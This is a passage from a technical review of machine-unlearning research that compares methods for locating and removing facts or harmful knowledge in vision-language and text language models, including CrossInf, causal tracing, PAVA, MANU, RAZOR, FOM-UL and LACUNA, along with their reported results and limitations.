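| Training to refuse, LoRA | 63.8 | 76.8 | 60.5 | 70.8 |

With NPO, text training reduced accuracy by 41% on text questions but only 14% on image questions, a shortfall of 27 percentage points. Image training reduced accuracy by 45% on image questions and 26% on text questions, a shortfall of 19 points. Averaged over four methods, each with full training and with LoRA, the shortfall was 21.2 points from text to images and 12.2 from images to text. The shortfall from text to images was larger in all eight cases, and also in a model with 32 billion parameters.

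The two findings may differ because the models had to forget different things. A model can learn to refuse anything that looks harmful, whether in text or in an image. To forget a person's birthplace, it has to break the link between the birthplace and every way of identifying that person, and text training covers only the name. The image version of the training passage still states the birthplace in words, which could explain why training on it also affects answers to text questions. The training loss probably doesn't explain the difference, since training the model to refuse gave the same asymmetry as the other methods.

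The modality in which a model first learned a fact also matters. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in that modality had similar effects in both modalities. But when models had learned facts from images, unlearning from written descriptions mainly reduced accuracy on descriptions. This would explain Balaji and colleagues' result if the models had acquired their harmful knowledge from text. It does not explain the UNLINK-VL result, because Qwen3-VL presumably also learned most of its facts about famous people from text.

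In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that text unlearning can fail to carry over to images. They used only text to unlearn groups of memes from the language models inside Qwen and InternVL systems, but the full systems could often still recover the target when given the image. Balaji and colleagues tested CrossInf only on harmful requests, where transfer from text to images was already strong, so it is unknown whether selecting components would help with facts or memes.

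## Where other methods place knowledge shared by images and text

Influence functions are one way to choose which parts of a vision-language model to change. Researchers can also restore an activation and see whether the answer returns, cut the attention between two groups of positions, compare how strongly neurons respond to different inputs, or check whether forgetting and retaining change the weights in different directions. They have tried most of these methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, so it is possible to compare the layers each method identifies.

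### Restoring a clean activation

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) adapted causal tracing to facts about people. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, a set of fictional profiles with portraits, and asked questions such as "Where does this person live?" They then swapped in another person's portrait or, for text questions, another person's name, rather than adding noise as in the Space Needle example. Next, they restored one component's clean activations at one group of positions, such as the image positions. The component's indirect effect is the resulting rise in the log probability of the correct answer.

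With portraits, the feed-forward parts of layers 7 to 12 had the largest effects, at the image positions. With names, the effects came much earlier, in layers 0 to 5. Attention mattered mostly at the last position, in the middle and later layers. Ko and colleagues suggest that the model can use a name almost at once but must first assemble a face from many image tokens. If so, the model looks a person up in different layers for images and text, and unlearning only in the layers used for faces could leave it able to answer when given a name.

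Causal tracing can't distinguish a layer that stores a fact from one that passes it on. To test for storage, Ko and colleagues copied the fine-tuned weights into the original model, which had never seen the profiles. Copying only the feed-forward weights gave 79% of the improvement from copying both feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%, so the two overlap. The gain from each additional layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, though it depends on the order of copying, which ran from the bottom layer up. The experiment is better evidence of storage than tracing alone, but it only shows where fine-tuning put some new facts. Facts about real people from the original training may be stored elsewhere.

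They also compared the squared gradients for questions about identity with those for questions about visible things, such as hair colour. The overlap was smallest in the language model's feed-forward parts and largest in the image encoder and projector. Squaring removes the sign, so this measure, like CrossInf's gradient norms, cannot show whether two tasks push a weight in the same or opposite directions.

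Their unlearning method, PAVA, trains adapters on the feed-forward matrices of the quarter of layers with the largest indirect effects for portraits, excluding layers 0 and 1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it selects layers 7 to 10, 13 to 15 and 18. It omits layers 11 and 12 even though they are in the reported peak, so the differences between neighbouring layers are probably small. PAVA needs no retain set. It applies NPO to the facts and trains the model to keep its earlier answers about clothing, hair and background in the same portraits.

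| LLaVA-1.5-7B, correct answers about portraits (%) | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| NPO, adapters in all layers | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| PAVA | 46.0 | 63.5 |
| Gradient difference, with a retain set | 44.0 | 66.5 |

PAVA did better than NPO on both measures, and a simple method with access to a retain set did better still. All the scores in the first column are multiples of 2, which suggests the test had 50 questions. Each method ran only once.

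Ko and colleagues also ran the control missing for CrossInf, though on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They applied NPO to equally large sets of feed-forward layers, without the training on visible details.

| Layers trained in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Largest indirect effects | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Middling effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Smallest effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
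| Random | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The choice of layers clearly made a difference. The model was ruined in the last two rows, which is odd because training every layer at once left accuracy on other people at 73.5%. The random sets may have included layers 0 and 1, which PAVA avoids, or the training may have been too aggressive for them. Comparing the sets at the same level of forgetting would be fairer.

The ranking of layers was very stable across separate groups of people. The rank correlation between groups averaged 0.95, and their top seven layers were the same or differed by one. Influence rankings of layers in text-only models have been far less consistent. However, the questions were of the same kinds for every group, so the tracing probably identifies the stage at which the model processes a portrait rather than where it stores one person's details.

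Tracing requires little computation. Ranking the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 by their feed-forward effects at the image positions takes 34 forward passes per question (one with the right portrait, one with the wrong portrait, and one per layer with activations restored) and no gradients.

### Cutting the connection between image and text

Attention knockout removes connections within a model to test their effect on its answer. The experimenter stops one group of positions from attending to another in a few neighbouring layers, for example the question's words to the image, and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) did this with models of the LLaVA family in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They found that general information about the image reaches the question's words in the lower layers, followed by information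 about the objects relevant to the question in the middle layers. The combined information then moves to the last position of the input in the higher layers.

This agrees with the late attention effects that Ko and colleagues found at the last position. It shows the route information takes, which helps explain how the modalities combine, but it does not show which weights store a fact. The feed-forward layers process each position separately, so no attention link runs through them. The study did not involve unlearning.

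### Following a path of neurons

Scoring components one at a time ignores how each layer depends on the output of earlier layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore score whole paths of feed-forward neurons. Their method, MIP-Editor, builds a path layer by layer, starting at the first and adding the neuron that gives the path the highest score. Like SIMU, it computes scores by summing gradients as activations rise in steps from zero to their normal values, but it does this for the whole path at once. It uses the gradients themselves for text (integrated gradients) and their squares, an estimate of Fisher information, for inputs with images.

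MIP-Editor then sets the chosen neurons to zero and retrains only those neurons. The retraining pushes the internal representations of the forget examples towards a random direction and holds those of the retain examples in place. Because every path runs through every layer, the method produces no ranking of layers to compare with PAVA's.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MLLMU-Bench when the model has to forget 5% of the profiles.

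| | Forget set, images | Retain set, images | Forget set, text | Retain set, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 56.8 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 38.4 | 47.2 | 36.8 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before | 39.2 | 37.7 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after | 4.8 | 58.2 | 9.6 | 36.8 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the Qwen figures, which are much more dramatic than those for LLaVA but also suspicious. The questions appear to be multiple choice, and with four options a model that had never seen the profiles would still score about 25% by chance. A score of 4.8% suggests that the model systematically picks wrong answers or no longer responds in the expected format. The rise on the retain set from 37.7% to 58.2% probably comes from the extra training on retain examples. It can't be knowledge that the method preserved, because the model didn't show it before.

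In one ablation on Qwen, they edited only the path found with images, and accuracy on the forget set fell to 32.0% for images but stayed at 49.6% for text. Editing only the path found with text gave 36.0% for images and 41.6% for text. Editing one path therefore caused little forgetting in the other modality, which fits Ko and colleagues' finding that portraits and names take separate routes. Yet editing both paths reduced image accuracy by 34 points, compared with 7 for the image path alone and 3 for the text path alone. The two paths may interact strongly, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on that.

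In another test, Li and colleagues kept only the top neurons in each layer of Qwen and set all the others to zero. Performance peaked at about 512 neurons per layer when they chose neurons by path, but they needed about 8,192 per layer to come close to that peak when they chose neurons individually. The path neurons seem important to the model, but this held for the retain set as well as the forget set, so the result doesn't show that they hold the knowledge to be forgotten.

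The method could be slow. Li and colleagues report a formula for the amount of computation but no running times. The formula includes at least one forward and backward pass per candidate neuron per step, so hundreds of thousands of neurons and 20 steps would require millions of passes for one example, unless the program scores many neurons together.

### Comparing how neurons respond

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) presents MANU, a method that needs no gradients. MANU runs the model on image-text inputs and on text alone, and records the activations of neurons in the feed-forward layers of both the image encoder and the language model. It computes four statistics for each neuron: the size of its activations, how often it is active, how much its activations vary, and their root mean square. The neuron's score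 is the sum of these statistics on the forget set divided by their sum on the retain set. MANU then sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

Three of the four statistics measure a difference between the modalities. The first, for example, is

$$\frac{|\bar z_{\text{image-text}} - \bar z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar z_{\text{image-text}} + \bar z_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\bar z$ is the neuron's average absolute activation. A neuron that averages 3 on both kinds of input scores 0, and one that averages 3 and 1 scores 0.5. A neuron that responded equally to a person's face and name would therefore get almost nothing from these three statistics, although it is the obvious candidate for shared knowledge. MANU mostly looks for neurons that specialise in one modality, and it tries to cover both by removing specialists of each kind.

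The selection works only when few neurons are removed. When a tenth of the profiles were to be forgotten, removing 2% of the neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 10.8 points on the forget set and 1.8 on the retain set. Removing 10% lowered it by 14.3 and 12.5 points, so about three-quarters of the additional loss was on the retain set.

Three groups have tested MANU on this model and benchmark with 5% of the profiles to forget, and their results hardly resemble one another.

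| Tested by | Measure | Forget set, before and after | Retain set, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Multiple choice, images and text averaged | 51.7 → 41.3 | 46.1 → 43.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy on image questions | 56.8 → 56.0 | 51.6 → 52.1 |
| Ko and colleagues | Free answers about images, judged by a language model | 72.0 → 50.0 | 71.1 → 62.9 |

The measures differ, and the settings may too. Still, if a method can look useless in one paper and fairly strong in another, we can learn very little about which method locates knowledge best by comparing scores between papers.

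### Checking forgetting against retention

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, score a layer or attention head using the gradient of the forget loss, $g_f$, and the gradient of the retain loss, $g_r$. If $\theta_l$ are the component's weights, the score is

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|}\,\big(1-\cos(g_f,g_r)\big)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the two gradients point the same way, raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss, and the score is zero. At right angles the second factor is 1, and it is larger if the gradients are opposed. RAZOR updates the components that score above a threshold, then adds one more at a time until the model has forgotten enough.

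Unlike CrossInf's score, this one includes the direction of the gradients and the retain set. It does not cover the other modality, but it would be easy to extend by raising the score of components where the forget gradient aligns with the probe gradient and lowering it where the forget gradient aligns with the retain gradient.

Ranjan and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, to the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and to the image side of LLaVA-1.6, a successor of LLaVA-1.5. They do not list the layers it selected. In LLaVA-1.6, average recognition of ten celebrities fell from 97% to about 2%. Accuracy on general questions about images stayed at about 60%, while a separate perception score fell from 1,454 to about 1,319. SLUG, which edits one layer, left recognition at 2.6%, so choosing several layers brought little benefit here.

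These edits stop the model from recognising a celebrity's face but do not change the information about that person stored in the language model, so a question that names the celebrity should get the same answer as before. RAZOR is quick, though, taking 78 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 39 for SLUG and 667 for SalUn, which selects individual weights by their gradients.

### What unlearning changed in the CrossInf models

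Balaji and colleagues examined the internals of their models only after unlearning. They first measured how much each layer had changed. For each adapter, they took the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the product BA and multiplied it by the adapter's scaling factor, then added up the results within each layer. The totals were largest in layers 24 to 31 in all three models. However, they appear to come from ordinary unlearning of all the adapters, and the paper does not list the components that CrossInf selected.

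The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, as Balaji and colleagues' figures show. When they trained only the fusion mechanism on images, the total change was 13 in LLaVA, 60 in InstructBLIP and 162 in IDEFICS. They argue that fusion mechanisms with more capacity can carry more unlearning. But when requests included images, the share of answers without a refusal phrase fell by 36% in LLaVA and only about 7% in InstructBLIP, where the change was more than four times as large.

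The totals also depend on the number of adapters. The language-model adapters changed by 275 to 356 in total, while the two matrices in LLaVA's projector changed by 13. If there were 128 adapters, their average change was below 3 per matrix, compared with 6.5 for the projector.

Their other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares activations before and after unlearning:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

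$X$ and $Y$ hold one layer's activations for the same inputs in the original and the unlearned model, respectively, each with its average activation subtracted. A CKA of 1 means the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another. Balaji and colleagues used 100 inputs each of harmful text, safe text, harmful images and safe images. CKA stayed close to 1 in the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones, most of all for harmful inputs in the trained modality. In InstructBLIP the drop began earlier, at around layer 20.

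In five of the six combinations of model and direction, a lower CKA in the untrained modality went with stronger transfer. The exception was LLaVA after text unlearning, which refused nearly all the harmful images even though CKA for those images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning in LLaVA moved a decision boundary near the output rather than changing the representations.

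Another possible explanation is that unlearning shifted all the representations in the same way, which CKA does not detect because it subtracts the average. If unlearning added the same "refuse" vector to the representation of every harmful image, CKA would be exactly 1 even though the model now refused all of them. Comparing the average representations before and after unlearning would show whether this happened.

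### The layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B side by side

| Evidence | What it measures | Task | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing with portraits | Recovery of the answer from feed-forward outputs | Facts about people | Peak in 7–12; PAVA selects 7–10, 13–15 and 18 |
| Causal tracing with names | The same | Facts about people | 0–5 |
| Copied weights | Knowledge gained from fine-tuned feed-forward weights | Facts about people | 8–15 |
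| Adapter size after unlearning | Distance the weights moved | Harmful requests | 24–31 |
| CKA after unlearning | Rearrangement of activations | Harmful requests | The last layers |
| CrossInf's influence score | Estimated effect of small weight changes, from gradient norms | Harmful requests | Not reported |

None of PAVA's layers are among those that changed most in the CrossInf study. The two results need not conflict, because they measure different things, and a tiny model shows how much those measurements can differ. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so both have the same causal effect. The gradient for $b$ is four times the gradient for $a$, because each weight's effect is scaled by the other. With an input of 1, an error of 1 and damping of 1, the influence of the example on its own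 loss has a magnitude of 0.5 through $a$ and 0.94 through $b$. Plain gradient descent would at first move $b$ four times as far as $a$. AdamW, the optimiser in the CrossInf experiments, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it would move both about equally.

The tasks also differ. Making a model forget where somebody lives requires removing a link between a face and a fact, which Ko and colleagues' evidence places in the middle layers. For a model to refuse a request, only its response has to change, and that change can be made close to the output.

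The studies also changed different matrices. PAVA trains feed-forward parts, whereas Balaji and colleagues say their adapters are on the attention matrices, so their profile could not have shown a change in a feed-forward part. The two studies roughly agree about attention, since causal tracing also found attention's effects in the middle and later layers. But when Ko and colleagues trained attention around that peak in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers about the people to forget fell only from 84% to 74%. Balaji and colleagues' attention adapters, however, were enough to make their models refuse almost every harmful request in the trained modality.

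### Comparisons on the same model and task

MANU is the only one of these methods that two other groups compared with their own. Ko and colleagues compared it with PAVA on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Li and colleagues compared it with MIP-Editor on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both groups used MLLMU-Bench. PAVA's lead over MANU on LLaVA was four points on the forget set, which is two answers if the test has 50 questions. MIP-Editor's lead over MANU was 18 points on images. Ko and colleagues cite MIP-Editor but did not test it. Ranjan and colleagues compared RAZOR with four other methods on CLIP and with SLUG on LLaVA-1.6.

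Balaji and colleagues compared CrossInf only with unlearning without any selection. None of the five unlearning papers compares an influence ranking with causal tracing, neuron paths, activation statistics or RAZOR's ratio on the same model and task, and none applies causal tracing to harmful requests. One could do so in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing the picture of a bomb with a harmless one, restoring each layer's original activations in turn, and recording which layers bring back the harmful answer, or the refusal if the model has undergone unlearning. With adapters on both the attention and the feed-forward matrices, CrossInf could score the same layers for the same requests, and a rank correlation would measure how well the two methods agree.

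## Whether locating knowledge helps to edit or remove it

Researchers have tested whether knowing where a text-only model stores a fact makes that fact easier to change. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they judge success differently. Some check only whether the model's answers change. Others also measure the damage to its other abilities, or check whether the removed information returns after further training.

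### Predicting the best layer to edit

The editing method ROME replaces a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix. In GPT-J it uses layer 6 by default, because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, gives large effects in the early and middle layers. The layer with the largest effect varies widely between facts, and for many it is in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues asked whether an edit works better in the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited.

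They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

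This result could partly be a ceiling effect, because ROME works almost perfectly at nearly every layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

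Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have added to the residual stream. The averaged tracing results did lead to a good layer, layer 6, where ROME scores 99%, but almost any other layer would have done nearly as well.

### Editing attention heads chosen at random

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where the evidence for a location looked strong. The case involved inference-time intervention, an earlier method meant to make a model more truthful. It trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to separate true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the intervention worked far better with the selected heads than with 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>).

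Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair. The method computes its vectors from the same activations it uses to select the heads, so a head with a poor classifier may also get a poor vector. They therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on pairs of true and false answers and let it write only through the chosen heads:

$$r' = r + (a^\top o)\,W b$$

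Here $r$ is the attention part's normal output, $o$ holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W$ is the output matrix. Both $a$ and $b$ are learned, but $b$ must be zero outside the chosen heads.

With the 16 selected heads, this edit was about as effective as training the output matrices without restriction. However, the random heads that had failed before were now often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five matched unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. The originally selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

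The single-head edits restrict $b$ to one head but do not restrict $a$, so the strength of an edit written through one head can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment still shows that a weak editing method can make a location look special only because the method works well there. LoRA training is a strong method, so random sets of adapters might also have done well in the CrossInf experiments.

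### Unlearning when the location is known

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding test for unlearning. They studied value vectors, which earlier research suggests hold facts. Each neuron in a feed-forward part has one value vector, and the part's output is a weighted sum of these vectors. Lee and colleagues used three existing methods to rank the vectors by their relevance to a tenth of the TOFU questions about fictional authors. They then applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors and, for comparison, to a random 10%.

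A model usually loses more of the knowledge it should keep the longer unlearning runs, so comparing two methods at a single point in the run can be misleading. Lee and colleagues plotted forgetting against retention over the whole run and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

| Value vectors trained | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
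| Highest activation scores | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The random selection did best on both models, although its lead over WAGLE on Llama is within the variation between random seeds. The test is somewhat unfair to WAGLE, which ranks single weights and works best when it selects most of them. MemFlex was also designed for a different unit, the LoRA module.

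These methods might have failed because they chose the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the information:

1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set only. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

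The table gives the areas for four unlearning methods, averaged over five random seeds. WGA is a form of gradient ascent, DPO is preference training like NPO, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set.

| Method | Llama, other vectors | Llama, known vectors | OLMo, other vectors | OLMo, known vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
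| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the location made no detectable difference (every p-value was above 0.3). Five seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the choice of unlearning method clearly mattered much more, changing the area by 0.2 on OLMo.

Lee and colleagues also trained the vectors directly to make each feed-forward part match its outputs in the ideal model from step 1. Training the other vectors worked about as well as training the vectors that held the information.

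For example, if training on the forget set raised one of two weights by 1, lowering the other by 1 restores their original sum but leaves both weights different from their original values. Lee and colleagues' scores can't distinguish this kind of cancellation from removal.

### Side effects in different layers

Causal tracing can also point to layers that are harmful to edit. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) unlearn a fact by changing feed-forward matrices in three layers so that the fact's subject leads the model to end the text instead of answering. They used 1,000 prompts to trace facts in two Llama models and one Qwen model. In the Llama models, the effects at the last word fragment of the subject peaked in the lowest layers. They report that editing those layers "significantly compromises the model's general capabilities", but give no figures. They instead edited the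 middle layers, where tracing showed the largest effects at the end of the prompt.

Causal tracing therefore still narrowed the choice to two regions of layers, but only trial edits showed which was safer to edit. When Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B by editing the safer region, the average probability of the original answers fell from 22.1% to zero, and from 19.6% to 5.1% for paraphrased questions. However, accuracy on similar facts that the model should have kept also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%.

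No single region may suit every case. *Behemoth* (January 2026) finds that the best layers depend on the kind and size of the edit.

Two unlearning methods from September 2026, TULIP and FOM-UL, choose layers separately for each task. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, present FOM-UL, which scores layer $l$ by

$$\mathrm{Sig}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_l L_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\nabla_l L_{\text{retain}}\| + \epsilon}$$

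A high score means that changing the layer affects the loss on the forget set much more than the loss on the retain set. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. FOM-UL trains the highest-scoring layers first and adds more, one at a time, until the model has forgotten enough. Unlike RAZOR, it ignores the directions of the gradients.

The most useful results compare unlearning in selected layers with ordinary unlearning, using the same basic method. The table shows scores out of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B on a TOFU test of world facts.

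| Method | Remaining memorisation (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.24 | 2.07 |
| Gradient ascent, FOM-UL's layers | 2.96 | 2.42 |
| NPO | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| NPO, FOM-UL's layers | 1.58 | 2.34 |

Selection improved forgetting in both cases without any real loss of retained knowledge. The layers FOM-UL selected also did better than early layers alone or larger sets. A random set of the same number of layers would be a stricter control than either.

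Ranjan and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten material returned. Adversarial prompts recovered it in 11.6% of cases after the full version of FOM-UL, compared with 16.5% for the next best method. Another risk is quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. If weights are rounded to one decimal place, an unlearning step from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears because both round to 0.5, while a step from 0.52 to 0.58 survives because 0.58 rounds to 0.6. Concentrating the changes in a few layers should therefore help, because each weight moves further.

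FOM-UL's protection against quantisation was limited in practice. Quantising the weights to 4 bits raised its memorisation score from 1.24 to 2.44, about the same as its closest competitor's 2.42. The rounding argument also applies to any small set of layers, whether or not they contain the facts, so surviving quantisation would not show that the facts had been located correctly.

### Where a model looks up facts

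The best evidence that location can matter comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, because these methods measure effects on the output. The fact itself enters the residual stream earlier, at a stage they call fact lookup, when feed-forward layers add information about the subject.

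Suppose a model stores each athlete's sport in a separate weight $u_i$. It completes sentences with strength $v u_i$ and answers multiple-choice questions with strength $w u_i$, where $v$ and $w$ are the same for every athlete. Setting $v$ to zero makes the model fail at all the sentences, but it can still answer the multiple-choice questions. Retraining on a few athletes restores $v$, which also restores sentence completion for all the other athletes. If unlearning instead sets every $u_i$ to zero, the model fails at both tasks, and retraining on some athletes does not restore the others.

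Guo and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they trained the feed-forward parts of those layers. They compared this choice with selections of the same number of weights made by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a fast approximation to causal tracing) and at random. The table shows the share of correct answers, including those on the general-knowledge test MMLU, after they trained the models to forget who plays basketball.

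| Components trained | Basketball players, sentences | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| All feed-forward parts | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Everything | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |

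When Guo and colleagues trained only the components chosen by attribution patching, the model completely stopped giving the answers in the format used for training, but it still chose the right sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training only the lookup layers made the forgetting carry over to multiple choice. So did training every component, which lowered accuracy to 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The main advantage of training only the lookup layers was therefore that the model kept slightly more general knowledge.

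Unlearning with the randomly selected components removed hardly any knowledge, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. Insufficient tuning may explain this. In their editing experiments, Guo and colleagues used the same learning rate for the random selection as for the causal tracing selection, although they had found that the best rate varied between selections.

The methods differed more clearly on a harder task, in which Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a new, false sport. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they led the other selections by more than 40% in the share of questions answered with the new sport.

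Next, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, in their appendix they describe random selections and training the whole model as "competitive" in this test. The results are therefore good evidence against using causal tracing as a guide but much weaker evidence for using fact lookup. On CounterFact, a broader collection of facts, the models relearned no more than 7% with any selection, so that test could not rank the selections.

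### Marking the weights in advance

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, went further than Lee and colleagues and marked individual weights before the models learned the information. They took 1,200 invented people with details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. Each group received its own 5% of the weights, chosen one by one at random from all layers except the last two. (The pool also left out the input embeddings and the normalisation weights.)

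They then continued pretraining two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough. Three groups supply the forget set and three supply the retain set, so the forget data belong to a known 15% of the weights in this pool. For each of four kinds of detail, the test uses 100 people to forget and 100 to retain.

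After unlearning, each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well these scores separate the marked weights from the rest. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked weight scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two marked weights score 5 and 2, and three unmarked ones score 4, 1 and 0. The marked weight scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random changes give 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues tried several kinds of score, including whether unlearning reversed the original change, and reported the highest AUC for each method.

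They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits feed-forward matrices in layers 4 to 8, MemFlex selects modules where the forget and retain gradients differ, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO. For comparison, OracleGrad trains only the marked weights, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives results for e-mail addresses in the smaller model. The first two columns show the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

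| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

OracleGrad's AUC is high by design, because it can change only the marked weights. An AUC based on the size of each weight's change would be 0.915 if about a sixth of the marked weights had not changed. The more informative result is that SimNPO removed most of the answers even though its changes targeted the marked weights barely better than chance.

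In the larger model, MemFlex forgot about as much as OracleGrad for all four kinds of detail, with similar MMLU scores and an AUC of 0.500. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that training other weights can change the answers just as well. However, after MemFlex the model assigned very low probabilities to the answers it should have kept, even when it still produced them, which is a warning sign. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

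Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, asked about each person the models were meant to forget 200 times, and counted how many people's details leaked at least once. E-mail addresses leaked for many people after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, for fewer after SimNPO, and for the fewest after OracleGrad. They conclude that precise unlearning is linked to real erasure.

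Other results weaken that conclusion. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad, although its AUC was again close to 0.5. After MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its training loss and in the number of weights it changes, so its advantage may not come from the location of those weights. The experiments lack a control that applies OracleGrad's loss to a random 15% of the weights.

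The design also limits how well LACUNA can test methods like CrossInf. Because the marked weights are scattered at random, every layer contains about the same share of them, and a marked weight is no more likely than an unmarked one to be in the layers a method selects. Any method that selects whole layers or matrices would therefore score near 0.5, however well it chose. Boglioni and colleagues also tried marking whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised about equally well. Marking whole matrices would allow a fair test of a method that ranks matrices. Boglioni and colleagues did not test any influence-function method, but WAGLE ranks single weights and could be tested on LACUNA as it stands.

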